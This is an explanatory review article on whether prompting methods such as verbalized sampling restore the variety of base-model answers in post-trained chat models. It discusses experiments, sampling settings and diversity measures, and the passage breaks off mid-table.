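# Measuring whether prompting restores base-model diversity in chat models

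## The claim under test and what it assumes

A chat model tends to give similar answers each time it receives the same open-ended request. Its base model, trained only to continue text, gives far more varied answers. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that changing the prompt to ask for several answers at once, each with its probability, can restore most of that variety. In their opening example, five separate requests for a joke about coffee all return the same joke about coffee getting mugged, while a single request for five jokes with probabilities returns five different ones. On a poem-writing task, they report that the prompt recovers about two thirds of the base model's diversity, and they conclude that aligned models "retain significant inherent diversity".

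The claim concerns what happens to the variety of a model's answers when developers turn it into a chatbot. If a prompt can restore that variety, the training only suppressed it, and anyone can recover it by writing a longer request. Otherwise, the variety may be gone from the weights (the numbers inside the model that training adjusts), and only someone able to retrain the model can restore it. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) argue in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* that diversity collapse, the fall in variety among answers to one prompt, "cannot be addressed at inference time alone". Inference time is when the model is in use.

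### Base models, chat models and repeated answers

Developers train a base model on a very large amount of text, much of it from the web, to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. This training does not teach it to follow instructions. Given the prompt "Write a metaphor about time", the model may well write a metaphor, but it may also continue with another worksheet exercise or the comments under a blog post.

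A chat model is a base model that has gone through post-training, which teaches it to answer requests as an assistant. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) describes the stages of post-training in two open model families, Tülu 3 and OLMo 3. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on instructions paired with example answers. Direct preference optimization then trains it on ranked answers, and finally reinforcement learning rewards outputs that are verifiably correct. An older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), also starts from the fine-tuned model. People compare pairs of answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict their choices. The chat model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for differing too much from the fine-tuned model.

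Base and chat models both write by sampling. At each step the model assigns a score z to every token it could add. The software turns the scores into probabilities proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature, then draws one token at random and repeats the step with the longer text. At T = 1 the draw follows the model's own probabilities; a lower temperature favours the likeliest tokens, and a higher one gives unlikely tokens more of a chance. Because the draw is random, one prompt sent six times can return six different answers. Diversity here means the variety among those answers. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, separates it from the pluralism of a single reply that lists several viewpoints, which current models tend to favour. Dhingra also notes that variety is not good in itself; for example, six answers to a question about the capital of France should all name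 the same city.

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, made an early systematic measurement of the loss of diversity. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts and drew 16 summaries at temperature 1 for each of 500 inputs. After RLHF, summaries of the same post were much more alike in both word sequences and meaning, though a measure based on contradictions between answers showed no real difference. They compared against the model after supervised fine-tuning, so the result excludes any diversity that fine-tuning had already removed. They also found no meaningful difference on general instruction-following, and suspected that their measures, designed for short texts, were unsuited to the longer answers there. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*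 (2026) compares actual base models with their instruction-tuned versions. On Reddit conversations, the base model varied more in both wording and meaning in every pair tested.

### Suppressed or destroyed

Zhang and colleagues have a theory of why the variety should still be there. People who rate answers, they argue, favour familiar text. Write base(y) for the probability that the base model gives to an answer y, and u(y) for the answer's real usefulness. The reward that raters' choices teach is then u(y) + α log base(y), plus noise, where α measures the taste for the familiar. To test for that taste, they took 6,874 pairs of answers to which raters had given equal marks for correctness. Raters still found the more typical answer more helpful, with α at 0.57 or 0.65 depending on which base model supplied the probabilities. If RLHF then reaches its mathematical optimum, the chat model's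 probabilities are

chat(y) ∝ base(y)^γ × exp(u(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β,

where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the base model.

Suppose that four metaphors for time are equally useful, so that the exponential term drops out, and that the base model gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If we set γ to 5 for illustration, the most likely metaphor rises from 40% to 79% and the least likely falls from 10% to less than 0.1%. In this pure case of suppression, the least likely metaphor almost never appears in repeated sampling, but its probability is still above zero and the order of the four is unchanged.

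The exponent γ acts on whole answers much as a low temperature acts on tokens, so by the same arithmetic, raising the temperature might counteract it. But the software applies temperature to one token at a time, so raising it also makes tokens that spoil the sentence more likely. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) reports a negative result for recovering diversity this way, though only in one family of small models, and does not settle whether prompting can recover it. Zhang and colleagues instead change the prompt so that the most likely response is itself varied. The most likely response to "tell me a joke" is the stock joke, but for "give me five jokes with their probabilities" it is a spread of jokes, which they argue can approximate the spread the base model learned.

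The theory covers only preference training, which is less of post-training than the claim requires. Fortier and colleagues found that answers had already converged after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference data was used, and that later stages added only modestly to the convergence. In Zhang and colleagues' own poem test, direct prompting (repeated calls that each ask for one answer, with no request for variety) also lost more diversity during fine-tuning than in the preference stage that followed.

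The superficial alignment hypothesis, which *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) sets out to define more exactly, is a broader idea that would also cover fine-tuning. It holds that a model gains nearly all of its "knowledge and capabilities" in the training that produces the base model, and that post-training mainly selects the format of its replies. If so, a base model's variety ought to survive all of post-training. The same paper rightly notes that nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities" precisely enough to settle the matter, and critics have used the loose definitions to argue against the hypothesis.

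*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) describes an experiment that trained three models toward one side of cultural-value disagreements, such as individualism against collectivism, and tested during training whether an explicit instruction could still bring out the other side. At the start it nearly always could. As training went on, instructions failed more often, mostly on questions where the model could no longer identify which answer expressed the requested view. Further fine-tuning only on recognising the views restored much of the lost response to instructions. A failed prompt therefore does not prove that training destroyed an ability, since a little retraining may recover it. The experiment pushed models hard in a single direction, on multiple-choice questions, and the paper does not present it as a description of commercial chatbots.

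Karouzos and colleagues tested less than the wording of their verdict suggests. They followed the Olmo 3 models through post-training, then stopped the reasoning versions from writing out their reasoning before they answered, and variety did not return. That is good evidence that the reasoning format was not the cause, but it does not show whether asking for variety would help. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) tested such a request. Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models wrote stories, and one of the prompts requested several at once with an instruction to make them diverse. Diversity rose but remained below that of the base models. Under direct prompting, the gap also widened with model size, because larger base models varied more and larger chat models varied less.

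The base model may not be so varied either. Fortier and colleagues asked base models, which had no post-training, to complete "Here is a metaphor about time", and the Llama 3.1 model compared time to anything from a rubber band to a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." before the prompt, as a chatbot might, 87% of that model's metaphors used a river. They conclude that the convergence is latent in the base model and that post-training reveals and amplifies it. Their test covered five topics and small models, but it shows that "the base model's diversity" is ambiguous because the amount depends on the prompt.

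### An example to score

The eighteen answers below are invented. Each column has six answers to the request "Write a metaphor about time", with the idea behind each in italics.

| | Base model | Chat model, direct prompting | Chat model, prompted for variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Time is a river with no banks. *Flowing water* | Time is a river that never stops. *Flowing water* | Time is a river that never stops. *Flowing water* |
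| 2 | Time is a thief in soft shoes. *Thief* | Time is a river that never stops. *Flowing water* | Hours slide past like water downhill. *Flowing water* |
| 3 | Time is a rubber band. *Rubber band* | Time is a river that never stops. *Flowing water* | Our days drift along one patient stream. *Flowing water* |
| 4 | Time is a worm in the apple. *Worm* | Time is a river that never rests. *Flowing water* | Minutes form a current beneath every boat. *Flowing water* |
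| 5 | Posted by admin in Poetry, 14 comments. *Unusable* | Time is a river that never waits. *Flowing water* | Time robs each house it visits. *Thief* |
| 6 | Time is a is a is a *Unusable* | Time is a river that never sleeps. *Flowing water* | Years carve us with small chisels. *Sculptor* |

Real chat models behave rather like the middle column. Answers collected in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compare time to a river, one "ceaselessly flowing, carrying us along its currents" and another "constantly flowing forward". In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) sampled 750 time metaphors from 15 chat models and found a river in 80.5% of them, along with many rarer comparisons.

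The labels in the table follow the same rule as theirs. An answer's idea is its "vehicle", the thing to which a metaphor compares its subject. "Time robs each house it visits" therefore counts as a thief, although the word never appears. A usable answer is coherent, on topic and good enough for the purpose, which rules out the blog footer and the stuttering fragment. The base model gives four usable ideas, the chat model gives one under direct prompting, and the prompted chat model gives three.

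### Wording, meaning and ideas

The first four answers in the right-hand column share hardly any words, so their lexical diversity, the variety in words and word sequences, is high. Semantic diversity, the variety in meaning, is harder to judge by eye. Water running downhill suggests loss, and a current under a boat suggests a hidden force, so the sentences differ somewhat in meaning. Researchers usually estimate such differences from embeddings, lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that related texts lie close together. But all four answers use the same idea, flowing water, so a writer who had rejected the river would have no use for the other three.

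Diversity can rise at one level while falling at another. When Karouzos and colleagues gave fiction prompts to Olmo 3, the lexical diversity score rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the reasoning version, while the semantic diversity score fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The reasoning version produced similar stories in more varied wording.

An embedding measure is not enough to tell whether outputs differ in substance. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026), prompts for diversity cut the overlap in word sequences among the outputs of GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3.5-Flash by 33.6%, and the similarity of their embeddings by 28.0%. But the mix of instructional forms, such as the kinds of feedback given on an essay, barely changed, so a teacher would have received much the same advice in different words. Schaeffer and colleagues similarly found, for metaphors, that rewording the prompt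 raised embedding diversity without significantly increasing the number of distinct ideas.

### What "matches" can mean

A prompted chat model could match its base model by showing the same amount of diversity, by giving the same answers with similar frequencies, or by showing the same amount of diversity among usable answers only. Zhang and colleagues use all three senses. They aim to recover the base model's "diversity level", which is an amount, but they explain their method by saying that the prompted list approximates the distribution the base model learned, which concerns the answers and their frequencies. In a footnote, they also allow the theory to be restricted to meaningful responses.

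The claim that prompting restores the same amount of diversity is the easiest to check but the least informative. A chat model could match the base model's score exactly by comparing time to six things no base model had mentioned. In the example, both models compare time to a river and a thief, but the prompted model omits the base model's rubber band and worm and adds a sculptor.

Counting every answer also overstates the base model's useful diversity. Most measures will count a blog footer as variety because it is so unlike a metaphor. This problem is common, as Springer and colleagues note that many base-model outputs are low in quality or off topic. A chat model that stops producing such outputs will score lower on diversity, even though it has lost nothing that a reader would miss.

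Which sense to test depends on the purpose. Someone who wants options for a poem needs varied, usable answers, wherever they come from. Simulating a population of speakers requires the right answers at the right rates. Showing that post-training suppressed the base model's variety requires the prompted chat model to give the base model's own answers, or at least a good share of them, because a capable chat model might invent new variety on request. Zhang and colleagues' two-thirds figure compares amounts of variety, using a score computed from embeddings, so even if it is accurate, it doesn't show whether the prompt recovered the base model's variety or produced new variety.

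## Getting comparable answers from the base model

A tester who wants a metaphor from a chat model can ask for one. A base model only continues text, so the tester has to write the start of a document in which a metaphor would come next. That document could be a worksheet, a list of quotations or a conversation with a chatbot. This opening, or frame, affects how varied the answers are, so the same base model can get different diversity scores with different frames.

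The reason is that a base model has learned from many kinds of document. Its answers to a prompt are a mixture of what each kind would contain:

P(answer | frame) = Σ P(kind | frame) × P(answer | kind, frame),

where the sum runs over the kinds of document. Suppose that chatbot replies compare time to a river 90% of the time and that all other documents do so 20% of the time (both figures are invented). If the frame leaves a 10% chance that the text is a chatbot's reply, the river appears in 27% of answers. If the frame raises that chance to 90%, the river appears in 83%. The model is the same in both cases, and neither figure has a better claim to be its true rate.

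### Three frames for one metaphor

Fortier and colleagues tried three frames on three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and drew 100 metaphors per frame on each of five topics. The first frame was plain continuation of "Here is a metaphor about time". The assistant frame put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of that text. The few-shot frame listed three familiar metaphors, starting with "Life is a journey with no final destination", and the model completed a fourth.

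Plain continuation produced the most varied answers. For nostalgia, Llama 3.1's answers included "a form of schizophrenia" and the smell of vanilla in a grandmother's kitchen. Under the assistant frame, all three models gave time machines, warm blankets and ghosts. The table shows the most common idea for each topic under the assistant frame and its share of the answers.

| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
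|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% |
| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% |
| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% |
| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% |
| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% |

Llama used the river in 87% of its answers about time, which is the highest of the fifteen figures; the median is 34%. Time is an unusually stereotyped topic. On the other four topics, no model used any one idea in more than 56% of its answers, so the assistant frame narrowed the range of answers but did not reduce it to a single stock reply.

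The variety under plain continuation is also hard to measure. Fortier and colleagues extracted the idea in each answer with a fixed text pattern that expects a sentence such as "time is a river". Plain continuations often did not fit this pattern, as when OLMo 3 described nostalgia as "like a rusty old bicycle you've left in the shed for years". They acknowledge that this makes extraction unreliable, and treat the messiness as a sign of diversity. Some of it surely is, but extracting the wrong word can also make one idea count as several. The assistant frame also gave the most uniform answers in every model when measured with embeddings, which do not rely on this extraction. But embeddings reflect sentence form as well as ideas, so they do not fully show how much of the difference is in the ideas.

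The choice of examples in a few-shot frame also affects the answers. In a follow-up on time metaphors, Fortier and colleagues varied how conventional the examples were. After well-known comparisons (a rollercoaster, a drug, a storm), 82% of the answers used a river. After less usual ones (a library, a garden, a kettle), only 27% did, and most of the rest were spread over 26 other ideas. After a mixed list, 64% used a river. The model seems to have matched how conventional the examples were. It was not simply copying them, since none of their ideas became a common answer.

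*LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) found a related effect with a measure that needs neither a parser nor embeddings. This measure, the branching factor, is the effective number of tokens a model chooses between at each step. It equals the exponential of the average entropy over the answer's steps, where each step's entropy is −Σ p log p and p is the probability of each possible next token. A model that always chose between two equally likely tokens would score 2.

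In Yang and colleagues' experiment, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model wrote most of each answer, but a small chat model supplied one word whenever the base model's most likely next token had a low probability. Most of these insertions came early, and the branching factor fell. Yang and colleagues infer that a few stylistic words such as "Sure" are enough to steer a base model towards predictable text that it could already write. But the chat model's words were inserted exactly where the base model was uncertain, so they may have determined content as well as style. The fixed opening in the metaphor test is cleaner evidence, because "Happy to help" contains no hint about time.

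### Does the uniformity come from pretraining?

Fortier and colleagues attribute the convergence to pretraining, which produces the base model. If they are right, the variety in a base model's answers under plain continuation is a poor target for a prompted chat model, because much of it would disappear once the base model answered as an assistant.

A comparison of training stages found that answers were already similar right after supervised fine-tuning, but it cannot show whether fine-tuning made them similar. It left out the base models, which would have needed special prompt framing to give coherent answers. The comparison used 100 open-ended requests from Infinity-Chat, a collection of user queries, and sampled 50 answers to each request from four models at each post-training stage. In the smaller OLMo 3 model, the average cosine similarity between answers to the same request was 0.79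 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.82 after preference optimization and 0.83 after reinforcement learning. In the smaller Tülu model, the figures were 0.71, 0.80 and 0.81, so preference optimization increased similarity more there. The requests that drew the most uniform answers stayed much the same from stage to stage.

To separate those possibilities, Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model themselves. They used 950 general instructions with answers, none about metaphors, and added 30 metaphors on other topics to teach the format. That was enough to bring out a favourite idea for most of the five topics. They then added one metaphor about each topic and retrained:

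- When the added metaphors used the idea that was already commonest, that idea appeared in 48% to 92% of answers, depending on the topic.
- When they used the sixth commonest idea, it appeared in 1% to 12%.
- When they compared the topics to food, the new ideas did not take hold. After training on a metaphor that likened time to a sandwich, the model still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers.

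Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can amplify a convergence but cannot introduce one. Their follow-up weakens the second half of that claim, because the model did learn the implausible metaphor for time once the training data contained five to seven copies of it. The original result shows only that an unlikely answer is hard to teach with a single example among roughly a thousand, and commercial fine-tuning sets are far larger.

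*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) reports an answer that fine-tuning seems to have introduced. When told to "Pick a word", the OLMo 3.1 32B base model never produced "serendipity" in 199 attempts. After supervised fine-tuning, it was the most common answer, at 27 out of 198. The word is rare in the fine-tuning data, but the data include simulated calls to a random-word tool, which returns "serendipity" most often. The base model's true rate could still have been as high as about 1.5%, so it may already have had a small chance of producing the word. But even if so, fine-tuning raised that rate to 14%, which is more than revealing an existing favourite. Two smaller model families never produced the word at any stage.

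Parikh's main result, however, supports Fortier and colleagues, and it also shows how raw continuations can mislead. The census has 96 requests such as "Name a tree", and Parikh identified the most common answer to each among 105 chat models. The OLMo 3.1 base model, sampled by raw continuation, gave that answer 23% of the time, and the fine-tuned version gave it 54% of the time. This gap may overstate how much of the agreement fine-tuning created, because continuations that don't answer the question lower the base model's percentage.

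Parikh therefore compared the probabilities that each base model assigned to about six popular answers per request, instead of sampling answers. Base models already ranked the chat models' favourite answer first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% expected by chance. For OLMo 3.1, the figure was 68% both before and after fine-tuning, but fine-tuning raised the favourite's share of the probability from 0.44 to 0.58.

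*The Alignment Tax* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion to Fortier and colleagues. It compares the base and chat versions of Qwen3-14B on 200 questions, with ten answers to each. When answers were grouped by shared word pairs, the base model averaged 9.26 groups per question and the chat model 3.58. The paper attributes the difference to alignment, meaning instruction-tuning and RLHF, and rules out pretraining as a cause, but one base-model score cannot establish that. Parikh also found a wide gap between raw continuations and fine-tuned answers, even though the models already favoured the same answers before fine-tuning.

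Springer and colleagues provide better evidence that post-training data matter. They fine-tuned 2.5-billion-parameter models on sets of about 200,000 short stories, divided evenly among 5, 14 or 48 subjects. Models trained on fewer subjects wrote a narrower range of stories. The base model could probably already write easily about subjects such as gardens and treasure hunts, so the result is compatible with the failure of the sandwich metaphor. Pretraining may largely determine which answers a model can easily adopt, while the fine-tuning data determine how many of them it keeps using.

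Another difficulty is that the model's favourite metaphors changed with the method used to get answers. Under the assistant frame, Llama 3.1 most often called nostalgia a time machine, language a bridge and hope a light. After fine-tuning on the metaphor format, its favourites were a photograph, a map and a compass. Of the favourites under the assistant frame, only the river and the shadow remained. Fortier and colleagues suggest that a base model holds several latent preferences and that different prompts or training data expose different ones. This is plausible but hard to refute, because almost any favourite of a chat model could count as latent.

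A "base" model may also have seen many instructions with answers before post-training began, which complicates the comparison. In the models that Springer and colleagues trained from scratch, instruction data made up 9.6% of the pretraining mixture. Fortier and colleagues suspect something similar in Qwen3, which needed less guidance than the other two models before its answers converged. An assistant-style opening may therefore lead a base model to imitate earlier chatbots, in which case the uniformity would come from chatbot text in the pretraining data rather than from the way people write. Imitation is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since a list of well-known metaphors also produced the river metaphor without mentioning an assistant. However, a list of clichés itself encourages the model to add another.

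The evidence supports the moderate claim that base models already favour many of the answers that chat models repeat, and the right frame reveals this preference. Post-training may still destroy some variety, since the metaphor tests cover only one task and small models, and larger base models may vary more.

### Temperature, top-p and where to stop

The sampling settings also affect how varied the answers are. Besides temperature, most software has a setting called top-p, which keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to p and discards the rest, so top-p 1.0 keeps every token. Fortier and colleagues normally used temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9, but tested other values on their fine-tuned Llama model. The most common idea made up 39% of answers on average at their usual settings, 30% at top-p 1.0, and 48% at top-p 0.7. When they instead raised the temperature to 1.2, its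 share fell to 28%.

Looser sampling settings make a base model's answers more varied, but they also harm those answers more than they harm a chat model's. Yang and colleagues tested this on science and mathematics questions by raising temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 and top-p from 0.9 to 1.0. Accuracy fell from 78% to 63.5% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model, but only from 78.5% to 75.9% for its chat version. The two drops were closer in size for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models, where the base version fell from 54% to 37% and the chat version from 63% to 50.5%. Yang and colleagues used temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9 for their main measurements, partly to keep the base model's text coherent.

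A common solution is to sample the base and chat models with the same settings. Karouzos and colleagues sampled all their models at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, although the recommended settings for the Olmo 3 base model are temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.7. Averaged over 15 tasks, the base model's embedding diversity was 11% lower at the matched settings than at the recommended ones (0.323 instead of 0.368), and its lexical diversity was 18% lower. The effect varied greatly by task, with embedding diversity about a third lower on one set of programming problems but 10% higher on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles.

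That increase is less puzzling given that the comparison changed top-p as well as temperature. Suppose four possible next words have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. At temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.7, the software keeps only the first two. At temperature 0.6, the probabilities become about 0.63, 0.27, 0.08 and 0.01, and top-p 0.95 keeps the first three, so in this example the lower temperature setting leaves more words to choose from. Because both settings changed, the 11% does not measure the effect of temperature alone.

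Karouzos and colleagues reasonably call these differences modest compared with the 62% of embedding diversity that their reasoning models lost in supervised fine-tuning. Matching the settings also worked against their finding, because it made the base model less varied and so left less diversity to lose. In a test of whether prompting restores diversity, the same bias makes prompting look more effective. For example, a prompted chat model that scored 0.30 on the same measure would reach 93% of the base model's diversity at the matched settings, but only 82% at the recommended ones.

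Sampling at temperature 1.0 and top-p 1.0 arguably best represents what the base model learned, because it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. It also produces more broken text, which a later section covers. Using the same settings for both models is better for showing what changes when a user switches only the model.

The tester must also decide where an answer ends, because a base model may keep writing after it has answered. Fortier and colleagues cut base-model metaphors at 30 tokens, and Springer and colleagues cut stories at 512. Cutting too late includes unrelated text, and cutting too early may remove the idea. For short answers, cutting at the end of the first sentence or line is usually safer than cutting at a fixed number of tokens. The cut also affects any measure that averages over tokens. Yang and colleagues found that the branching factor usually falls as an answer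 gets longer, in both base and chat models.

Some tasks make it easier to get comparable answers from the base and chat models. For their story test, Springer and colleagues started the base model's text with "Once upon a time" and asked the chat model for a story beginning with those words. Both models then continued the same opening, and the base model needed neither examples nor an assistant's greeting.

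### Reporting a range

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) has a design worth borrowing, although its task was to predict a decision at the end of a dialogue. It tested base and chat models both with and without the chat template, the markers that divide a conversation into turns, and then tried 14 other wordings. Crossing the model with the format in this way helps to separate the effect of post-training from the effect of the prompt. For diversity, a workable procedure is:

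1. Write at least two frames for the base model, one a plain continuation and the other an assistant-style opening. If a few-shot frame is necessary, try both conventional and unusual examples, and keep the likely answers out of them.
2. Sample each frame at temperature 1.0 and top-p 1.0, then again at the chat model's settings. If the results differ much, change one setting at a time to find out which is responsible.
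3. Fix the stopping rule before looking at any answers, and draw the same number of answers in every condition.
4. Read some of the output from each frame, and record how often the model gave no answer or the parser misread one.
5. Report the base model's score for every frame and setting, with the highest and lowest as the ends of a range.

If a prompted chat model scores above the whole range, it is at least as diverse as the base model on that measure, whichever frame is used. If its score falls inside the range, the result depends on the frame. For instance, a chat model that used a river in half of its time metaphors would rely on it less than the base model did after well-known examples (82%), but more than it did after unusual ones (27%). The plain frame is the harder test, and the more relevant one for a claim that prompting restores the variety a model had before it became an assistant.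 The assistant frame measures how much of the gap remains when both models answer as assistants.

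## Sampling the prompted chat model

The base model's answers come from separate calls, so none of them affects another. Many prompts for variety, however, produce several answers in one call, and the chat model writes each answer with the earlier ones in its context. This makes repeats easy to avoid, so a model that would give the same few jokes in separate calls can look more varied than it is.

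### What each kind of prompt samples

| Kind of prompt | Example | Answers per call | What each answer depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | "Tell me a joke about coffee" | 1 | The request |
| Persona | "You are a retired sailor", then the request | 1 | The request and the persona |
| Originality | "Tell me an unusual joke about coffee" | 1 or more | The request and any earlier answers in the call |
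| List | "Tell me five jokes about coffee" | 5 | The request and the earlier jokes in the list |
| Another one | "Tell me another joke about coffee" | 1 per turn | The request and the conversation so far |
| Verbalized sampling | "Tell me five jokes with their probabilities" | 5 | The request, the earlier jokes and their probabilities |

Personas can keep the answers independent. If the tester picks one of K personas at random for each call, every answer is a separate draw from a mixture:

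P(answer) = (1/K) Σ P(answer | persona k).

Chen, He and colleagues (2026) used this design in *One Model, Many Modes* with system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a user's request. On mathematics problems, with the number of answers fixed at 20, embedding diversity rose from 0.071 with one system prompt to 0.101 with ten. But a second model wrote those prompts, and a search selected them for the different behaviour they produced, so some of the variety came from outside the chat model. That doesn't matter to someone who wants varied answers, but it weakens the result as evidence that post-training had only suppressed the variety.

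*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses bare labels such as "You are role 1", which do not supply ideas to the model. But it also trains the model to answer differently under each label, so its results do not show what prompting can do alone. It includes one small test of a prompting method that uses random strings as a source of variation. Before this training, Qwen3-8B gave about 18 different shades in 100 answers to "Name a shade of blue", and about 16 with the random strings. After the training, it gave 40.

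Asking for originality changes which answer is most likely, but repeated calls may then return the same unusual answer. *IDEAFix* (Carichon, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on design problems using 25 prompts, most of them based on creativity techniques such as brainstorming. Some prompts produced more original ideas, but the models' outputs remained homogeneous. One of the control prompts already requested "as many diverse and creative solutions as possible", so the experiment provides little evidence about the gain over direct prompting. The experiment also didn't fix the number of ideas per list. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 10.4 and Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 20.2, so Grok produced about twice as many ideas from the same number of calls.

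Researchers who use language models to simulate survey respondents face the same choice between separate calls and lists. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) calls these slow and fast sampling. Slow sampling generates responses one at a time and resets the model between responses, while fast sampling requests a large batch at once. Researchers who use fast sampling in preprints often justify it by cost and scale, which are not reasons to treat a batch as independent respondents.

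### Verbalized sampling

Verbalized sampling, which Zhang and colleagues published at ICML in 2026, is the best-known prompt of this kind. In their ready-made system prompt, they instruct the model to write five responses per query, each with a text and a numeric probability, and to "sample at random from the full distribution". The user's request follows unchanged. In one variant the model reasons before it writes the list, and in another the user requests five more responses over several turns.

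Another version asks for only unlikely responses, such as those with probabilities below 0.10. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, lowering the threshold increased diversity. This version is a poor choice for comparison with the base model because it tells the chat model to leave out the answers the base model gives most often.

In the theory behind the method, post-training raises the base model's probability for each whole answer to the power 1 + α/β because raters prefer familiar text. The 1 comes from the penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the base model, and α/β comes from the bonus, of strength α, that raters give typical text. The measured values of α, 0.57 and 0.65, are positive, which supports the direction of the bias. An answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival had 42% to 47% higher odds of being rated more helpful. Zhang and colleagues also checked four other preference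 datasets against five base models, and the preferred answer was the more probable one in 52% to 62% of pairs. However, GPT-4 rather than people had rated one of those datasets, and this check did not hold correctness constant.

But those values of α cannot be used directly in the exponent, because Zhang and colleagues estimated them from the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For two answers of 20 tokens each, an α of 0.57 on the per-token scale equals about 0.03 on the whole-answer scale. With an illustrative β of 0.1, the exponent would be about 1.3 instead of 6.7, and longer answers would bring it closer to 1. The bias exists, but the measurement does not show that it is strong enough to cause the collapse.

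The argument that a different prompt should help assumes complete collapse, meaning that the chat model always gives its single most likely response to any prompt. If asked for five jokes, the model would always return the same list, and picking from it at random would give each joke a probability of one fifth. If asked for jokes with probabilities, it would also return a fixed list, but picking according to the stated probabilities can reproduce an uneven distribution, which in principle could match the base model's exactly.

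The proof of that last step assumes that the list contains every possible answer and that the chat model states the base model's probabilities correctly. It shows that a suitable response exists, but not that a chat model would write it. A list of five jokes also cannot include every joke a base model might tell about coffee.

### Results in creative writing

Zhang and colleagues tested poems, stories and jokes, with 100 prompts for each and 30 answers per prompt. With list prompting and verbalized sampling, each call produced five answers, so each prompt took six calls. The diversity score was 100 × (1 − the average cosine similarity between the answers' embeddings). On average across models, verbalized sampling raised the score from 11.4 under direct prompting to 21.9 for poems, from 22.2 to 34.7 for stories, and from 30.0 to 62.5 for jokes.

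A plain list, without probabilities, scored 18.3 on poems, 29.6 on stories and 58.8 on jokes. The list alone accounts for about 66% of the gain on poems, 59% on stories and 89% on jokes, although Zhang and colleagues describe the probabilities as the key to the improvement.

They also asked people to rate pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). Each task used ten topics and one model, and 30 people rated 90 pairs. The table shows those ratings next to the same model's embedding score from the larger test.

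| Task and model | Measure | Direct | List | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Embedding score | 13.4 | 22.2 | 28.2 |
| | Human rating | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, DeepSeek-R1 | Embedding score | 24.8 | 41.8 | 49.0 |
| | Human rating | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, Qwen3-235B | Embedding score | 28.2 | 59.2 | 64.0 |
| | Human rating | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

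For jokes, human raters saw a large improvement from the list and little more from the probabilities. For stories, the list raised the embedding score by 69% but barely changed the human rating, and only verbalized sampling produced an improvement that raters noticed. Raters judged stories by plot, so the embedding score may have reflected differences that did not affect the plot. They judged poems by rhythm and imagery, so the poem ratings are weak evidence of whether the ideas differed.

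Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored quality, which the human study did not measure. The average score for poems barely changed, from 61.9 under direct prompting to 61.0 under verbalized sampling. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's own poems gained 9.1 points, while the other eight models lost about 2 points on average, including a loss of 7.2 for Llama 3.1 70B.

Zhang and colleagues report that smaller models lose more quality and gain less diversity. On poems with the standard prompt, that pattern depends on which pair of models one looks at:

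| Model | Change in diversity | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | +6.4 | −4.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | +4.6 | −4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +6.2 | −3.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +14.8 | −0.6 |

The larger Gemini model did much better than the smaller one, but the larger GPT model did slightly worse. When GPT-4.1 reasoned before writing its list, its diversity rose by 15 points and its quality fell by 8.1. Four models are too few to establish a trend with model size.

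### Independent tests

In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked models for all the answers they could think of, with and without probabilities. They measured coverage, the total quality of the different answers as a share of the best possible total. With 200 answers to each open-ended request, asking for probabilities lowered GPT-4o's coverage from 24.8% to 19.6% and Llama 3.1 8B's from 26.1% to 23.8%. When they put the instruction in the system prompt, as Zhang and colleagues do, asking for probabilities raised coverage by less than one percentage point in both models. This is not an exact replication of Zhang and colleagues' work, because the prompts requested every possible answer instead of five, but it suggests that the benefit of stating probabilities depends on the wording.

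The quality loss was much larger in a test of three small models by Chen and colleagues, with Qwen3 1.7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Another model judged the answers on scales from 1 to 5, over four sets of tasks that included creative writing and mathematics. These are the averages:

| Method | Quality | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
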